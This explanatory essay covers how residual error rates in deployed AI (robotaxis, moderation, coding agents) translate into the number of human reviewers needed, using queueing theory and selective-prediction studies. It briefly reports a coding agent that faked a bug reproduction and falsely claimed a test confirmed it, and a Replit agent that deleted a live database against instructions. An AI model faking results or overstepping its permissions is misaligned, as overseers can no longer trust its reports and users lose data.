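# Rare errors in deployed AI and the number of people needed to catch them

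## What is the long tail of errors, and why does it need people?

A deployed AI system handles most cases correctly and gets a small share wrong. That share is its residual error rate, which is what remains after the developers have tested the system and fixed the faults they found. Most of these remaining errors come from many different kinds of situation, each of them rare. Engineers call these situations the long tail because, on a graph that ranks kinds of situation from most to least common, the curve falls steeply and then runs for a long way just above zero.

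Companies pay people to handle the long tail of errors. Remote staff advise driverless cars that have stopped in front of something unfamiliar. Moderators judge posts that a platform's software could not classify, and programmers read the code written by coding agents (AI programs that write and change software on instruction). The number of people a system needs depends on how often it fails and on whether anyone can tell when it has.

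In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless-car safety for about thirty years, compares severe crashes to a lottery jackpot. Someone who studies a million Powerball tickets to learn what the game pays will almost certainly never see the grand prize, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million, and so will miss the outcome that players care about most. Similarly, a large record of ordinary miles can contain no severe crashes, even though they determine whether the car is safe. The tail also holds a huge number of different rare events, so the chance of meeting at least one of them is far larger than the chance of meeting any particular one.

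### Counting in nines

Engineers measure reliability near 100% in nines. A system that is right 99% of the time has two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts errors to a tenth. The textbook section *Nines of Reliability* gives the formula k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the share of cases the system gets right and k is the number of nines. By this measure, going from 62% to 63% adds 0.012 of a nine, while going from 99.9% to 99.99%, less than a tenth of a percentage point, adds a whole one.

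For a system that handles a million cases a day, the steps look like this:

| Share correct | Nines | Errors per day | On average, one error every | Errors per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 | 9 seconds | 3,650,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 365,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 | 14 minutes | 36,500 |

Most readers would think the last two percentages are nearly the same. Nielsen (2026) makes this complaint about the status pages of online services in *Can We Stop With the Uptime Percentages?* and would rather see hours. For one GitHub service, 98.31% uptime meant about 12 hours of trouble in 30 days.

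A figure in nines also means little without a definition of a case and a failure. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) takes a rate of about 2 disengagements per 100,000 miles from California's 2021 reports. A disengagement is a moment when the automation stops driving and a person takes over. If each mile is a case and each disengagement is a failure, that rate is 4.7 nines. If the failure is a fatal crash, human drivers reach about eight nines, since they have one roughly every hundred million miles.

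The number of nines in a reliability figure also doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of the overall reliability score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a good average. They note that aviation has a separate target for the worst outcomes, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

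### Why the next nine is hard

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called the problem a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work. He was not sure whether his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla. He also recalled a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, in about 2014, after which he thought the finished product was close.

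Koopman's *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* puts the share of driving that computers could handle thirty years ago at 98%. Handling the last 2% on even one cross-country drive took until early 2026. The developer Jason Gorman, whom Nielsen quotes, thinks that for coding agents the step from 90% to 99% is as hard as everything before it, and the step to 99.9% is as hard again.

These are practitioners' impressions, not measurements, and neither Karpathy nor Koopman specifies exactly what the percentages are percentages of. Karpathy also changed his low opinion of coding agents within months of that interview. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that he concluded they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. That judgment was about what agents can do, not how often they fail. There are better grounds than these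 impressions for expecting slow progress in the tail.

Rare situations provide few examples to learn from. At Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual events such as construction zones, debris and vehicles cutting in. Their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People then reviewed those miles and threw out 70%, leaving some 2,000 miles, or about 0.03% of the original total. A filter of this kind mostly finds rare events that its designers had already thought of.

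Liu and Feng work out what this scarcity does to training. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, which small change to its parameters would improve its performance. Suppose only a fraction ρ of the examples bears on safety. The others add nothing to the estimate on average, but they do add noise. Under a simplifying assumption of independence, the variance of the estimate is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the network trained on the critical examples alone. At one critical example in a million, that is a factor of a million. Training on critical examples alone would avoid the problem, but someone has to identify them first, and they include near misses as well as crashes. (Liu and Feng also wrote that driverless cars were well below human drivers in safety. That has dated; the argument about data has not.)

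The variety of errors is a separate difficulty, and probably a worse one. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagined two cases in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and allowed a billion miles of testing in each. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The testers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The testers again see about a thousand surprises, but nearly all are different, and together they cover only 1% of the kinds. Fixing every one increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million, a gain of 0.004 of a nine.

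This is more pessimistic than Karpathy's account. If every nine takes the same amount of work, a company with enough money and patience can keep adding them. In Koopman's second case, driving around and fixing whatever goes wrong makes almost no progress. It is unclear which case real roads resemble, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his next slide. His arithmetic also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise, which is too strict for any system that generalizes. Patel made a similar argument to Karpathy, saying that current models have enough common sense to understand, without special training, situations such as a person waving cars down the road. Karpathy doubted how much of that ability comes without extra work.

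Generalizing is hard partly because many odd situations combine ordinary things in unusual ways. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian with one hand on the pole of a stop sign, all things that will be in any decent set of training data. If the pole is in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around.

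The tail also changes while engineers work on it. Road crews close different lanes every week, and cities have their own customs, such as putting out chairs to hold parking spaces in Pittsburgh. Some repairs also fail. Earlier in 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into road works, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight later closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, but it still had to recall all 4,488 of its vehicles, and its remedy for now is to switch off freeway driving.

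*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) also reports that federal investigators are examining whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and that most of the violations came after the company said the fix was in place. Koopman suspects, but says it is only speculation, that unwanted behavior is harder to train out of systems that learn everything from camera input to steering as a single unit. Cars that make these errors can still have a good average safety record. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats in the article on the recalls.

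### Four jobs

People's options for handling a failure depend on whether the system gives any sign of it. A flagged case is one the system passes to a person because it has low confidence or cannot continue. A silent error is a mistake the system makes without indicating that it may be wrong.

When an AI system flags a case it can't settle, someone has to answer. For example, when a car's software can't tell whether a traffic light is red, it asks a remote assistant and acts on the reply. Each request shows that a person is needed, and the amount of work depends on the number of requests. The reply can be wrong. Koopman recounts that in San Francisco, a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car drove into the intersection, which led to a mishap involving a vehicle that was crossing on green. Nobody was seriously hurt.

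Silent errors require a different kind of work because nobody knows beforehand which cases contain them. Someone can review the output before it takes effect, as a programmer reads a change before adding it to a product. At three nines, the reviewer has to read 999 sound items for every faulty one. Or someone can audit a sample afterward, which is too late to stop the errors it finds but gives an idea of how many there are and what kinds.

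The remaining task is to repair the damage from errors that get through, whether they were silent or came from someone answering a flagged case badly. This can mean restoring a deleted post or a lost database, or pulling a car out of a ditch.

The programmer Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes a silent error that nearly got past him. In mid-2025 he had OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, look for the change that had introduced a bug. After some obviously wrong answers, it named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which was convincing and showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Something still felt off, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand. He found that the agent had built an artificial browser setup to fake the failure, though nothing in its report had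 pointed to a problem.

The number of people needed therefore depends heavily on how many errors the system flags itself. Koopman argues that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations their training left out, and that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it needed to ask for help. Cars from two companies have driven into freshly poured concrete.

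Rabanser and colleagues measure how well an agent's reported confidence separates its successes from its failures. They pair every task the agent completed with every task it failed, and calculate the share of pairs in which it reported more confidence in the success. With a score of 1, an operator could set a confidence threshold that sends every failure, and no successes, to a person. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on this and eleven other measures of how consistent, robust, predictable and safe the agents were. Overall reliability on these measures rose only slightly while accuracy climbed, and the researchers identify predictability as one of the two areas most in need of research. A more accurate system is therefore not automatically better at flagging its own mistakes. If most of the errors it stops making are ones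 it used to flag, the remaining errors will be harder to find.

### Cars, posts and code

Driverless taxis leave people the least time to step in. Koopman estimates that a remote helper may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand a chaotic scene, and a crash would have happened long before then. The car therefore has to get itself into a safe state before people can help. No one can undo a collision, but passengers, police and other drivers usually notice one immediately.

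Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules about what users may post, and software makes many of the decisions. A moderator can restore a post that the software removed by mistake, but can't undo people's exposure to a harmful post that it missed. Someone whose post is removed has good reason to notice and appeal. When a harmful post stays up, the company may not notice until a viewer reports it, and the people it was meant for may not want to report it.

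People can usually take their time checking a coding agent's work. A change can wait for review, and programmers can go back to an earlier version of the code, at least until the new one has touched real data. In an incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. People notice a mistake of that size quickly, but a security hole can sit in working software for months, and the first person to find it may be an attacker.

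## How does an error rate turn into a number of staff?

The simplest estimate multiplies the amount of work that reaches people by the time each piece takes:

staff on duty = cases per hour × review rate × handling time in hours ÷ utilization

The review rate is the share of cases a person looks at, and handling time is the time a person spends working on one case. Utilization is the share of a shift that staff spend on cases rather than on breaks, meetings and waiting for work.

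The error rate affects this formula only through the review rate, and how strongly it does so depends on flagging. Take the earlier example of a million cases a day, where three nines meant 1,000 errors. Suppose a review takes three minutes and a reviewer spends five hours a day on reviews. If the system flagged exactly those 1,000 cases, reviewing them would take 50 hours, or ten people. If it flagged none and people had to review every case, the work would take 50,000 hours, or ten thousand people. A fourth nine would reduce the staff needed from ten to one in the first case but leave it at ten thousand in the second.

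Real systems fall somewhere in between, and their operators have a lot of control over where. Nakrani's *Risk-Tiered Review and the Capacity Math*, a chapter of an online book, gives an invented example of 20,000 AI outputs a day. Reading all of them for three minutes each takes 200 reviewers. Reading only the riskiest 12%, for three and a half minutes each, takes 28. Showing reviewers better evidence cuts the time to 1.8 minutes and the staff to 15, and then halving the share of outputs reviewed cuts the staff to 8, all without any change in the AI's error rate.

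Handling time should include the work of repairing errors the reviewer misses, as it does in *Queue & AI* (2026), which models offices where AI drafts the work and people check it. If a check takes three minutes, and 2% of drafts contain an error that gets past the reviewer and takes an hour to fix, the average handling time is 4.2 minutes per draft. An office that could do the task by hand in four minutes would lose time by using the AI, even if the drafts arrived instantly. Handling time also depends on how carefully staff choose to check. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models doctors who can either confirm an AI's answer quickly or make their own diagnosis, and treats that choice as a response to their contracts. An employer who changes who is liable for mistakes may therefore change the handling time.

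### Why the average is not enough

The simple formula works well enough for document review, because a reviewer can let documents pile up at noon and clear them by evening. For urgent requests, such as help for a car that has stopped in a traffic lane, the calculation starts from the offered load, which is the average number of people busy handling requests. It equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the handling time in hours.

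If 1,000 machines each need one minute of help every two hours, they generate 500 requests an hour. The offered load is then 500 × 1/60, or 8.3 hours of work per hour. Nine people could handle that load if the requests arrived evenly.

Requests for help don't arrive evenly. If they come at random and help is always available, the number of people busy varies around 8.3 with a standard deviation of √8.3, or about 2.9. Ten or more machines would be getting help at once about a third of the time. With only nine people on duty, queues would be more common than this suggests, because the staff would have almost no spare time to clear one before more requests came in.

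The Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how much worse in 1917. For an offered load a and s people on duty, the Erlang C formula gives the probability that a request has to wait:

C(s, a) = W ÷ (F + W)

F = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)!

W = (aˢ/s!) × s/(s − a)

F adds up the relative weights of all the situations in which at least one person is free, and W does the same for the situations in which everyone is busy. The average wait, counting the requests that don't wait at all, is C × handling time ÷ (s − a). The formula assumes that requests come independently of one another at a steady average rate, and that people answer them in order. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones, and that no one gives up waiting. For the 1,000 machines it gives:

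| People on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93% | 76% | 68 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 49% | 18 seconds |
| 11 | 76% | 30% | 7 seconds |
| 12 | 69% | 18% | 3 seconds |
| 13 | 64% | 10% | 1 second |

Adding a tenth person cuts the average wait by 50 seconds, while adding a thirteenth cuts it by less than two seconds. The simple formula assumed a level of utilization, but here utilization depends on how quickly the operator wants requests answered. If nearly every request is to be answered at once, the staff will be idle for a third of the time.

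### The square-root rule

Erlang's formula is awkward to use by hand, and it hides the pattern. A much simpler rule comes very close to it:

staff = load + β√load

van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain why it works. The load covers the average amount of work. The second term is a margin for random variation, whose typical size is the square root of the load, and β (beta) is a number the operator picks according to how much waiting is acceptable. The mathematicians Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt proved in 1981 that if a service grows while β stays fixed, the probability of waiting settles at

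1 ÷ (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β))

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it up to β. That works out at about 50% for β = 0.5, 22% for β = 1, 8% for β = 1.5 and 3% for β = 2.

With β = 1.5, the 1,000 machines need 8.3 + 1.5 × 2.9 = 12.7 people, which rounds up to 13. At that staffing level, 10% of requests wait according to the exact formula, compared with 8% for very large services. That is close enough for planning. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016), which studies services whose customers come back for more help, also finds that such approximations are accurate in small systems.

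If the fleet grows to 10,000 machines that each request help as often as before, the load rises tenfold to 83, but its square root rises only from 2.9 to 9.1. The rule gives about 97 people, and about one request in ten still has to wait. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compare this with two other ways to grow. An operator that kept the old margin of about five spare people would have 88 on duty, and half of all requests would wait. An operator that increased the margin in proportion to the load would have 130 on duty, with more than a third idle at any time, and almost no request would wait.

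The saving of 33 people comes from pooling. Ten separate centers of 13 people would sometimes have a queue in one while staff sat idle in another, which can't happen in a single center. Splitting up a small team does even more harm. If each of the 13 people looked after their own 77 machines and never helped a colleague, the work and the headcount would be unchanged, but 64% of requests would wait, and the average wait would rise from one second to nearly two minutes.

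### What another nine saves

Suppose instead that the 1,000 machines improve and need help a tenth as often. The load falls to 0.83. The rule gives 0.83 + 1.5 × 0.91 = 2.2, so the operator needs three people, rather than the 1.3 it would need if staffing fell in proportion to the load.

| Machines | Each asks every | Offered load | People on duty | Share of time busy | Machines per person on duty |
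|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 hours | 8.3 | 13 | 64% | 77 |
| 1,000 | 20 hours | 0.83 | 3 | 28% | 333 |
| 1,000 | 200 hours | 0.083 | 1 | 8% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 hours | 83 | 97 | 86% | 103 |
| 10,000 | 20 hours | 8.3 | 13 | 64% | 769 |

In the small fleet, the first tenfold improvement cuts the number of people on duty by ten, and the next cuts it by two. Further improvements can't reduce it if someone must always be on duty. The margin for random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of requests, so once the load drops below β², which is 2.25 here, the margin is larger than the load and the remaining people spend most of their time waiting.

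So a small operator gets little staff saving from an extra nine, though it may want one for other reasons. It would do better to grow. After one tenfold improvement, the 13 people who used to serve 1,000 machines can serve 10,000. (Whether operators do grow like this, and what happens to the total number of overseers if they do, is a separate question.)

### Seats and payroll

All these figures count seats, meaning people on duty at any one time. A service that never closes has to fill each seat for 168 hours a week, and someone on a 40-hour week fills 40 of them. Each seat therefore takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people, or 4.9 if leave, illness and training take up 15% of paid hours.

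At 4.2 employees per seat, the 13 seats require 55 employees and the three seats require 13. Even the single seat for machines that each need help every 200 hours requires four or five employees, although requests take up only five minutes of each hour. The first fleet has 77 machines per person on duty but only 18 per person employed, so anyone comparing the supervision ratios of real fleets needs to know which kind each company is quoting.

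An operator can save some of this by leaving seats empty when demand is low. The saving is proportionally smaller than the drop in demand because of the same square-root effect, and a small center may already have only one seat filled and cannot cut further.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers approached the same problem from the other end, by asking how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure in 2003 that they called fan-out. They start from what happens when a person ignores a robot. Its effectiveness declines, and the time before it falls below an acceptable level is the neglect time. The person then has to spend some time getting it going again, which is, roughly, the interaction time. The formula is:

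fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Each machine in the running example works alone for 119 minutes and then needs one minute of help, so its fan-out is 120. Dividing 1,000 machines by 120 gives 8.3, the same as the offered load. Fan-out is therefore the maximum number of machines per person, reached only if no one is ever idle. When requests are random, staffing can get near that maximum only if machines wait for help or the pool is very large. The 13 people on duty in the example handle about 77 machines each.

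Olsen and Goodrich acknowledged other weaknesses in the formula. Engineers can lengthen the neglect time by making a robot slower, without making it more useful. They can also build a robot that works alone for hours but takes so long to instruct that the gain disappears. People who don't trust a robot step in before they need to, so the neglect time depends partly on the user.

The most serious problem is that interaction time isn't constant. It includes choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do, and telling it. With more robots, the choice takes longer and the person remembers less about each one. Olsen and Goodrich thought the effort of picking up the context probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. That effort is also hard to observe, since someone looking at a screen may not be thinking about the robot. Olsen and Wood,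 in *Fan-out*, therefore measured the fan-out people achieved and how long robots stayed active, and calculated the interaction effort from those.

A small increase in interaction time can make waits much longer when a team has little spare capacity. If picking up the context adds half a minute to every request from the 1,000 machines, the load rises from 8.3 to 12.5. Thirteen people can still just keep up, but by Erlang's formula 85% of requests now wait, and the average wait rises from one second to two and a half minutes. Reducing the share of requests that wait to one in ten again would take 18 people. Half a minute is a reasonable assumption, since Koopman's estimate for a chaotic scene was longer.

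### Estimates for driverless fleets

Around 2020, several researchers used queueing theory to estimate how many remote staff driverless cars would need. No large driverless service existed to supply data, so they used the disengagement rates reported by companies testing in California and guessed how long each case would take to handle.

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, estimated how many remote operators the United States would need if every car drove itself. He calculated that 25.3 million vehicles are on the road in the busiest hour of a Friday's day shift, and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift. Each would need help once every 397 hours, given Waymo's 2018 rate and an average speed of 45 kilometers an hour. He set the acceptable failure rate equal to the rate at which airline pilots become medically unable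 to fly, so only about one request in 11,000 could wait. He applied the Erlang C formula to each shift, added the results, and doubled the total because staff on 12-hour shifts would work four days and then take four off.

The estimate was 19,072 people if a request takes five minutes, 4,074 if it takes one minute and 37,538 if it takes ten. Even the highest figure is less than 1% of the 4.4 million people who worked as drivers in the United States.

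At this scale, a stricter standard adds proportionally few staff. The average load alone would take about 18,000 people, and allowing for random variation adds only around 6%. When Goodall tightened the acceptable failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion, the required staff grew by 6.3%. By contrast, the 13-person center would need 20 people, an increase of more than half, to reduce the share of requests that wait from one in ten to fewer than one in a thousand.

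The uncertain inputs matter far more. Using Waymo's 2017 disengagement rate instead of its 2018 rate raises the estimate from 19,072 to 166,328. Goodall also points out that a disengagement isn't the same as a request for help. Test drivers started some of the disengagements, and cars may have missed situations in which they should have asked for help. His national total also assumes a single pool of operators who can help any car. Competing companies with their own software and staff would lose part of the advantage of pooling.

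Goodall's figures for Uber show that improving reliability has diminishing returns in a fleet of more ordinary size. At five minutes per request, covering all of Uber's 2018 driving worldwide takes 47,840 remote operators if each car asks for help every hour and 5,204 if it asks every ten hours, a nearly tenfold reduction. Lengthening the interval from 1,000 to 10,000 hours reduces the number from 104 to 24, and the next tenfold increase reduces it to 8. The lowest number in the table is 4, which is enough to keep one seat filled around the clock. He assumed demand was the same at every hour, so Uber would need more operators at peak times.

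*Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many remote drivers individual cities would need. It assumes that 10% of cars are driverless, that each disengages once in 11,000 miles and that a case takes ten minutes. In its main model, a request is lost if every remote driver is busy, which is allowed to happen to one request in a thousand. The New York area would need 103 remote drivers at its busiest hour and Phoenix 43, though drivers in the New York area cover three times as many miles in total.

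The paper's abstract gives a more striking figure, that one remote driver can replace 14,840 human drivers. Those human drivers are average Americans who each drive 13,476 miles a year, mostly for personal travel, and a "remote driver" is one seat filled at peak hour, not one employee, so the figure doesn't measure how many jobs would be replaced. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's city estimates. New York's 103 people would cover about 9.4 billion driverless miles a year, so each would replace roughly 6,700 average drivers.

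A different design needs many more people. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied a scheme in which a car that predicts a problem sends its situation to a control center, where software simulates a batch of possible futures. A different person responds to each one, and the car uses whichever response fits what happens. This avoids the delay of human reaction time, but it needs perhaps a hundred people at once.

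Daw and colleagues found that, at one minute per response, a center handling all peak-hour traffic in the New York area would need 27 times as many people as there are futures in a batch, or about 2,700 people for a batch of a hundred. The multiple is 11.7 for Minneapolis and 21.5 for Los Angeles. Total driving distance in Los Angeles is more than twice that in Minneapolis, but the center needs less than twice the staff, so pooling requests from more cars still helps. Pooling doesn't help with larger batches. Doubling the batch size exactly doubles the staff, because all the futures in a batch arrive at the same moment and can't average out.

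The same thing happens in the 1,000-machine example. If every request went to ten people, the load would be 83, the same as for 10,000 machines with one helper each. But the approximation in Daw and colleagues' paper, again with β = 1.5, gives about 115 people instead of 97.

### Where the models break

Requests are often not independent, and batches are an extreme case of this. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a tree that falls across a road. The first car to reach it asks for help, and so do the cars behind it, for the same reason and for about the same length of time. They account for such clustering with the ratio of the variance to the mean, which is 1 for independent requests. When the ratio is 4, the margin for random variation doubles. The 13 people in the running example become 17, New York's 103 become 122, and Phoenix's 43 become 54. The proportional increase is larger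 for small centers because the margin is a larger part of their staff. This kind of margin would not cover an emergency that stops cars across a whole region. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares Goodall's 19,072 people with 147,000 simultaneous requests in such an emergency.

The standard models also assume that staff work at a constant speed and make no mistakes. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models when a system should pass cases to people, lists this among its limitations and suggests that speed or accuracy may fall as the backlog grows. If so, a backlog can make itself grow, because tired staff take longer or give worse answers, and both create more work. An operator that sends more cases to people to be safe could then get less accurate answers as well as slower ones.

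Long cases make delayed requests wait longer, even when the offered load is the same. One ten-minute case adds as much load as ten one-minute cases, so a fleet whose machines each need ten minutes of help every 20 hours also needs 13 people by the square-root rule, and one request in ten will again have to wait. But the average wait for those requests will be more than two minutes instead of 13 seconds, because when everyone is busy with long cases it takes longer for someone to come free. The average wait of a delayed request is the handling time divided by the number of spare people (staff minus load). Hampshire and colleagues calculated that holding that average to 20 seconds with ten-minute cases takes 30 spare people in a city of any size. New York's requirement rises only from 103 to 108 people, while Buffalo's rises from 13 to 35.

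Even this may be too optimistic if a few cases last far longer than the rest. *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017) notes that the original proofs behind the square-root rule relied on exponential handling times, and that later results are often hard to extend to other distributions. Remote help could easily produce such long cases. Most requests may need only a quick answer about a traffic cone, but occasionally a car gets stuck in mud and someone has to stay with it until a tow truck comes.

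Some remote work consists entirely of long cases. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) considers remotely driven trucks and includes a scenario in which 125 remote drivers replace 250 drivers in cabs. Pooling reduces the number of drivers because each can switch to another truck when one is standing still, but it can't reduce the hours of driving.

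## Which cases go to a human, and how are missed errors counted?

In the earlier example of a million cases a day with 1,000 errors, the operator needed between ten and ten thousand reviewers, depending on how well the system flagged its errors. Most real systems give some indication of doubt, usually a confidence score, and the operator sends the most doubtful cases to people. The number of reviewers this saves depends on how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones.

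### Choosing cases by confidence

Researchers call this selective prediction. The system answers a case if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes it to a person. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the standard definitions of coverage, the share of cases the system answers itself, and risk, its average error on those cases. The review rate is 1 minus coverage. Raising the threshold increases review and, if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve, which an operator can use to see how many errors would remain at each level of staffing.

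Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image recognition. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and their method finds a threshold that meets it with high probability. They tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They could guarantee a 2% error rate when the network answered for almost 60% of the images, which would leave the rest for someone else to label.

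The best threshold depends on costs. Under Chow's rule (1970), the system should answer only when the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of passing the case on. If a review costs $2, an escaped error costs $100 and reviewers make no mistakes, a case is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 2%. If the system is 99.9% accurate, the average case has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so reviewing cases at random would lose money unless an escaped error cost more than $2,000. If a score can identify the cases most likely to be wrong, reviewing only those can pay for itself even when errors cost much less.

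Suppose the operator in the example wants to catch 900 of the 1,000 daily errors, which would add a nine. Each reviewer still checks 100 cases a day and catches every error in them. The table rates the confidence score by its AUROC, which is how often it ranks a success above a failure. This is the same measure described earlier for AI agents.

| AUROC of the confidence score | Cases to review | Reviewers |
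|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random selection) | 90% | 9,000 |
| 0.68 | 73% | 7,300 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 2.3% | 230 |
| 1 (perfect selection) | 0.09% | 9 |

The three middle rows assume that the scores of errors and of correct answers follow bell curves of equal width. Even at a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.99, reviewers would read about 25 correct answers for every error they caught, because errors are so rare.

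If the AI improved to one error in 10,000 cases and its score got no better, catching 90% of the errors would still require reviewing about the same share of cases in every row except the last. An operator with a fixed reliability target would need fewer reviewers, since a more accurate system can meet it with less review or none. But an operator that wants the final error rate to keep falling along with the AI's has to keep nearly all its reviewers.

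A confidence threshold also doesn't account for whether a person would do better. Sending a blurred scan to a doctor wastes time if the doctor can't read it either. Learning to defer is meant to fix this by training the system on people's decisions as well as the right answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which answers cases, together with a rejector, which chooses the ones to pass on. If the AI is 70% likely to be right and the expert only 65%, the case should stay with the AI. If the AI is 90% likely to be right and the expert 99%, the case may still be worth passing on.

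Assigning cases to people is harder in a real workplace. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that if one expert is better than the AI and all the other experts, the best assignment in theory gives that person every case. The paper proposes a method that respects each person's capacity. When staff time is short, the cases to send first are those where a minute of human work most improves the chance of a correct decision, which may not be the ones where the AI is least sure. According to *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025), much of the research also assumes that the same expert provides the training data and later does the work, and collecting enough decisions from every new expert is often too expensive. That would be a serious problem for an employer with high staff turnover.

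### Sixteen agents and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much review AI agents would need in clinical auditing. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, gave 16 systems the same 750 cases. Each case has a patient's records and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent must find the relevant test results, apply the clinical standard, and either answer yes or no or report that data are missing or the case is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence as a percentage.

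The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the first half, they looked for the confidence threshold that sent the fewest cases to a clinician while keeping the combined reliability high enough. They define combined reliability as

c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is coverage, a is the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and h is the reviewer's accuracy on the rest. They then froze the threshold and applied it to the second half. To qualify at a target of 76%, a system needed more than an estimate above 76%. The lower limit of the estimate, at 95% confidence, also had to reach the target. The second half of the cases was necessary because a threshold that comes out best on one set of cases partly owes its place to luck.

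GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For the models to qualify, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60.

Both review rates look far too high at first. Getting from 72.8% to 76% means correcting 3.2 of the 27.2 wrong answers in every hundred, and a perfect reviewer who picked cases at random could do that by reading 12% of them. But no clinicians took part in the study, and the researchers assumed a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. They also wanted each policy to have a good chance of passing on the second half of the cases, so they chose thresholds that reached 81% on the first half, five points above the target. The effect of each choice is easy to work out:

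| Reviewer, goal and choice of cases | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, 76%, random cases | 12% | 13% |
| Reviewer right 90% of the time, 76%, random cases | 19% | 20% |
| Reviewer right 90% of the time, 81%, random cases | 48% | 49% |
| Reviewer right 90% of the time, 81%, least confident cases (the study's result) | 39% | 30% |

Most of the difference comes from the five-point margin. Under the study's own assumptions, choosing cases by confidence saved about 9 points of review for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5. (These savings are approximate, since the accuracy figures come from the first half of the cases and the review rates from the second.)

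Much of the review is therefore needed because there are so few test cases. Across the range of targets the researchers tried, 95% of policies qualified with the margin, but only 46% did without it. An operator with ten times as many test cases would have about a third as much uncertainty and could use a smaller margin.

The assumption about reviewers is harder to defend. Cases that confuse the AI may well confuse clinicians too, as Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge. They calculate that GPT-5.4's policy would fail if reviewers were right less than 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5's would fail below 67.7%. The assumption also means that no policy in the study can be more reliable than its reviewer. When the target is 85%, which the margin raises to 90%, every system needs people to review more than 90% of cases.

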